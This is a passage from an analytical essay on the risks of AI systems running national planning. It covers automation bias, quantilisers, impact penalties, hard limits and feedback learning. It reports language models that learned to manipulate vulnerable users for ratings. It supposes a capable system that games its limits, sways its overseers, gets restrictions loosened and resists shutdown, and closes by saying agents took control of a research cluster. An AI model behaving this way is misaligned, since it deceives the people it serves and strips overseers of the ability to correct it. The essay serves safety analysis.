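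Regulators may also test one version of a system while institutions run another. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that financial firms' checks assume a model stays the same between reviews, but some trading systems keep retraining after approval. Even in this heavily regulated industry, with its own money at stake, only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. The others may have unwritten rules.

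Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. They leave out military AI, and they contrast self-driving cars, where a crash is easy to blame on the company, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms do. Cruise lost its licence to run driverless cars after a poor safety record, but regulators have been much slower to act on social media. A national economic planner would be more like social media, because economists still argue about what caused recessions decades ago. A planner could therefore do harm for a long time before anyone proved it.

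### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval protects people only if the approver would notice a bad proposal. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice bad advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and they deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
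|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement automation bias. More experienced doctors were less prone to it, but even the best group got most cases wrong when the machine was wrong. The doctors were looking at the evidence themselves, in their own speciality, whereas an official reviewing an AI's tax plan would depend on forecasts that the same AI might have produced.

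Time pressure makes this worse. If a system sends an official 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, the official has about 29 seconds for each. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people must review every AI decision, they will usually either approve decisions without properly checking them or make their organization lose out to a less careful competitor. The two prefer audits, monitoring and automatic safety stops. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. If a company can be run that way, a government ministry might be too.

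The evidence on competitive pressure is mixed. TikTok's success pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Steamboat and mining companies once competed by cutting safety, until regulation largely stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign in 2025 that countries were adopting AI recklessly to keep up with each other. They argue that countries have little reason to, because a badly run system mostly harms the country that uses it. Nuclear power never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. But a government that was at war or feared falling behind might accept harm at home that it would normally refuse.

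An emergency can also shorten the long trial period that their argument relies on. When Covid-19 forced England to cancel school exams in March 2020, the exams regulator built a statistical model to assign grades to 18-year-olds. One of its main aims was to keep national results in line with previous years, which is a society-wide objective. Five months later, the model lowered 39 percent of the grades that teachers had recommended. National results were roughly what the regulator wanted, but able students at schools with weak past results lost university places. They protested, and ministers dropped the model within four days.

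That reversal supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than their critics, because every student could see the harm on results day. Emergency powers are harder to withdraw when the harm is less obvious. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. That emergency mainly authorises sanctions, but an AI given temporary control of food or fuel supplies could likewise keep that control because nobody wanted to risk taking it away.

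Checks on the technology don't necessarily cover its objective. Ghana is introducing a central review of every AI system that public bodies acquire. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana to review all public-sector AI acquisitions under new directive* lists the requirements as interoperability, data protection, cybersecurity, sustainability and training for local staff. These are sensible checks, but a system could pass them all and still maximise the wrong metric.

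### Limiting how hard a system optimises

If institutions might fail, designers can try to make the system itself safer. Marklund and colleagues proved that a little optimisation can beat none, but designers can't use their theorem to work out how much is safe. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a design with a more concrete guarantee. It starts from a trusted source of actions, such as the policies that human officials would propose. It then picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of those actions, such as the top 1 percent, instead of choosing the one with the highest score.

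No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. For any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source

Suppose officials would choose a ruinous policy once in a million decisions, and a flaw in the objective gives that policy the highest score. A maximiser would always choose it, but a 1 percent quantiliser would choose it only once in 10,000 decisions.

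The quantiliser also rules out the kind of policy that got around the KL penalty in Kwa and colleagues' work. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, the new policy took extreme actions one time in 100, while the trusted policy took them one time in a billion. The new policy was therefore ten million times as likely to take them, whereas a 1 percent quantiliser can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy.

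The guarantee weakens with repetition. Over 1,000 separate decisions, the system's chance of choosing the ruinous policy at least once rises to about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the officials. The guarantee weakens faster if the harm needs several unusual decisions in a row. If it takes three, and officials make each one once in 1,000 times, they would make all three once in a billion times. A system that quantilised each decision separately could make all three once in 1,000 times.

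A quantiliser is also only as safe as the source it copies, and China's officials in 1958 would have been a terrible source. It can do little that people would not have proposed themselves, which removes the main reason for using a very capable system.

### Penalties and hard limits

A designer who doesn't know what the objective leaves out can penalise large changes of any kind. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed measuring change by how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

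penalty = average over other goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

An agent that smashes a vase can no longer achieve any goal that requires the vase, so the formula penalises the agent even if nobody told it that vases matter. The formula also penalises gaining power, because power increases the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

Using this for a national objective is a problem because people often want large changes. In the invented example below, an AI chooses how to cut emissions. Its total score is the emissions score minus the penalty, which is first multiplied by a strength that the designer sets.

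| Plan | Emissions score | Penalty | Total at strength 0.5 | Total at strength 1 | Total at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulate homes | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Shut power stations at once | 30 | 40 | 10 | −10 | −90 |

With the penalty at strength 0.5, the system causes blackouts, and at strength 3 it does nothing. Strength 1 works, but the designer would have to know that in advance. Doing nothing is also a strange standard during an epidemic, when many people would die if the system did nothing. Some versions of the penalty even reward an agent for undoing its own good work. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

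Hard limits avoid the problem of choosing a strength. In the earlier example of a budget of 100 split among four goods, the system spent everything on the two goods it was scored on, and true welfare (the sum of the square roots) ended at 14.1. If the law requires at least 20 for each of the other two goods, the system chooses 30/30/20/20, and welfare is 19.9, almost the maximum of 20. If the law protects only the third good, the system chooses 40/40/20/0 and welfare is 17.1, but people could die if the fourth good is drinking water.

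A system also tends to push right up to its limits, as many of the HCFC-22 plants did by running exactly at their cap. Each limit therefore needs a generous margin, and the system must not be able to influence how people measure compliance. In a severe drought, every plan might break some limit, and someone would have to decide which one to break. Governments already face such choices, but they can debate them in parliament.

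### Learning what people want along the way

Designers would not have to fix the objective in advance if the system kept learning what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it could learn from comments people make as they watch it act, from answers to questions it asks when it is uncertain, or from its surroundings. They leave the conditions under which this would prevent catastrophe to future work.

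For Russell's uncertain machine, the value of asking depends on who answers. Suppose the system estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of harming them by 10 units. The table shows the expected value of each choice, ignoring any drawbacks of asking.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drop the plan | 0 |
| Carry it out without asking | 2 |
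| Ask someone who always judges correctly | 6 |
| Ask someone who approves every good plan but catches one bad plan in five | 2.8 |
| Ask someone who approves everything | 2 |

Automation bias therefore weakens this safeguard too. If asking causes a delay that reduces the outcome's value by 1, the system does better by asking the perfect judge but worse by asking either of the others. With either of those two, it would stop consulting people because it calculates that they would be better off if it didn't ask.

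Feedback can also become a proxy. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. A system that asked a whole population what it wanted could do the same, and most people would report that it was working well. Feedback also comes too late for some mistakes, because the damage is permanent before anyone complains.

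These safeguards have different weaknesses, so combining them would help. A quantiliser with hard limits, for example, would cause a disaster only if its source of actions was bad and a limit was missing. But a very capable system might defeat several safeguards at once by finding gaps in the limits, influencing the people it asks and persuading officials to loosen its restrictions. If it also resisted shutdown, people might not get another chance to fix the design.

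### Why the links should not simply be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities of everything that must go wrong can make the risk look reassuringly small. Suppose an objective certainly leaves out something essential, and each of the other five conditions (strong optimisation, wide authority, spread, failure to correct the harm, and permanence) has a 50 percent chance of being met. If the five are independent, the chance that all are met is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

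They probably aren't independent. Great capability could make a system better at optimising, more attractive to governments, more widely used, and harder to understand and correct. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI becomes extremely capable. If it does, each condition has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five is

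0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent

The total is much higher because each failure is a sign that the next is likely. In this example, once one condition is met, the chance of a second rises from 50 to 82 percent.

Greater capability could also make some conditions less likely. A more capable system might be better at warning people about harm, or governments might be more careful with it. The table keeps every condition at 50 percent overall and changes only how each one depends on capability. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic and are not an estimate of the risk.

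| Effect of great capability | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| None: the conditions are independent | 3.1% |
| Makes all five somewhat likelier (70% with it, 30% without) | 8.5% |
| Makes all five much likelier (90% with it, 10% without) | 30% |
| Makes four much likelier and one much less likely | 3.3% |
| Makes three much likelier and two much less likely | 0.4% |

However the conditions are related, the chance of all five can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If the chance of an AI system ever gaining wide authority were only 1 percent, the chance of all five would be at most 1 percent, even if the other four conditions were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could therefore settle much of the question by itself, but only if it also covers authority that a system takes without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained control of a research cluster.
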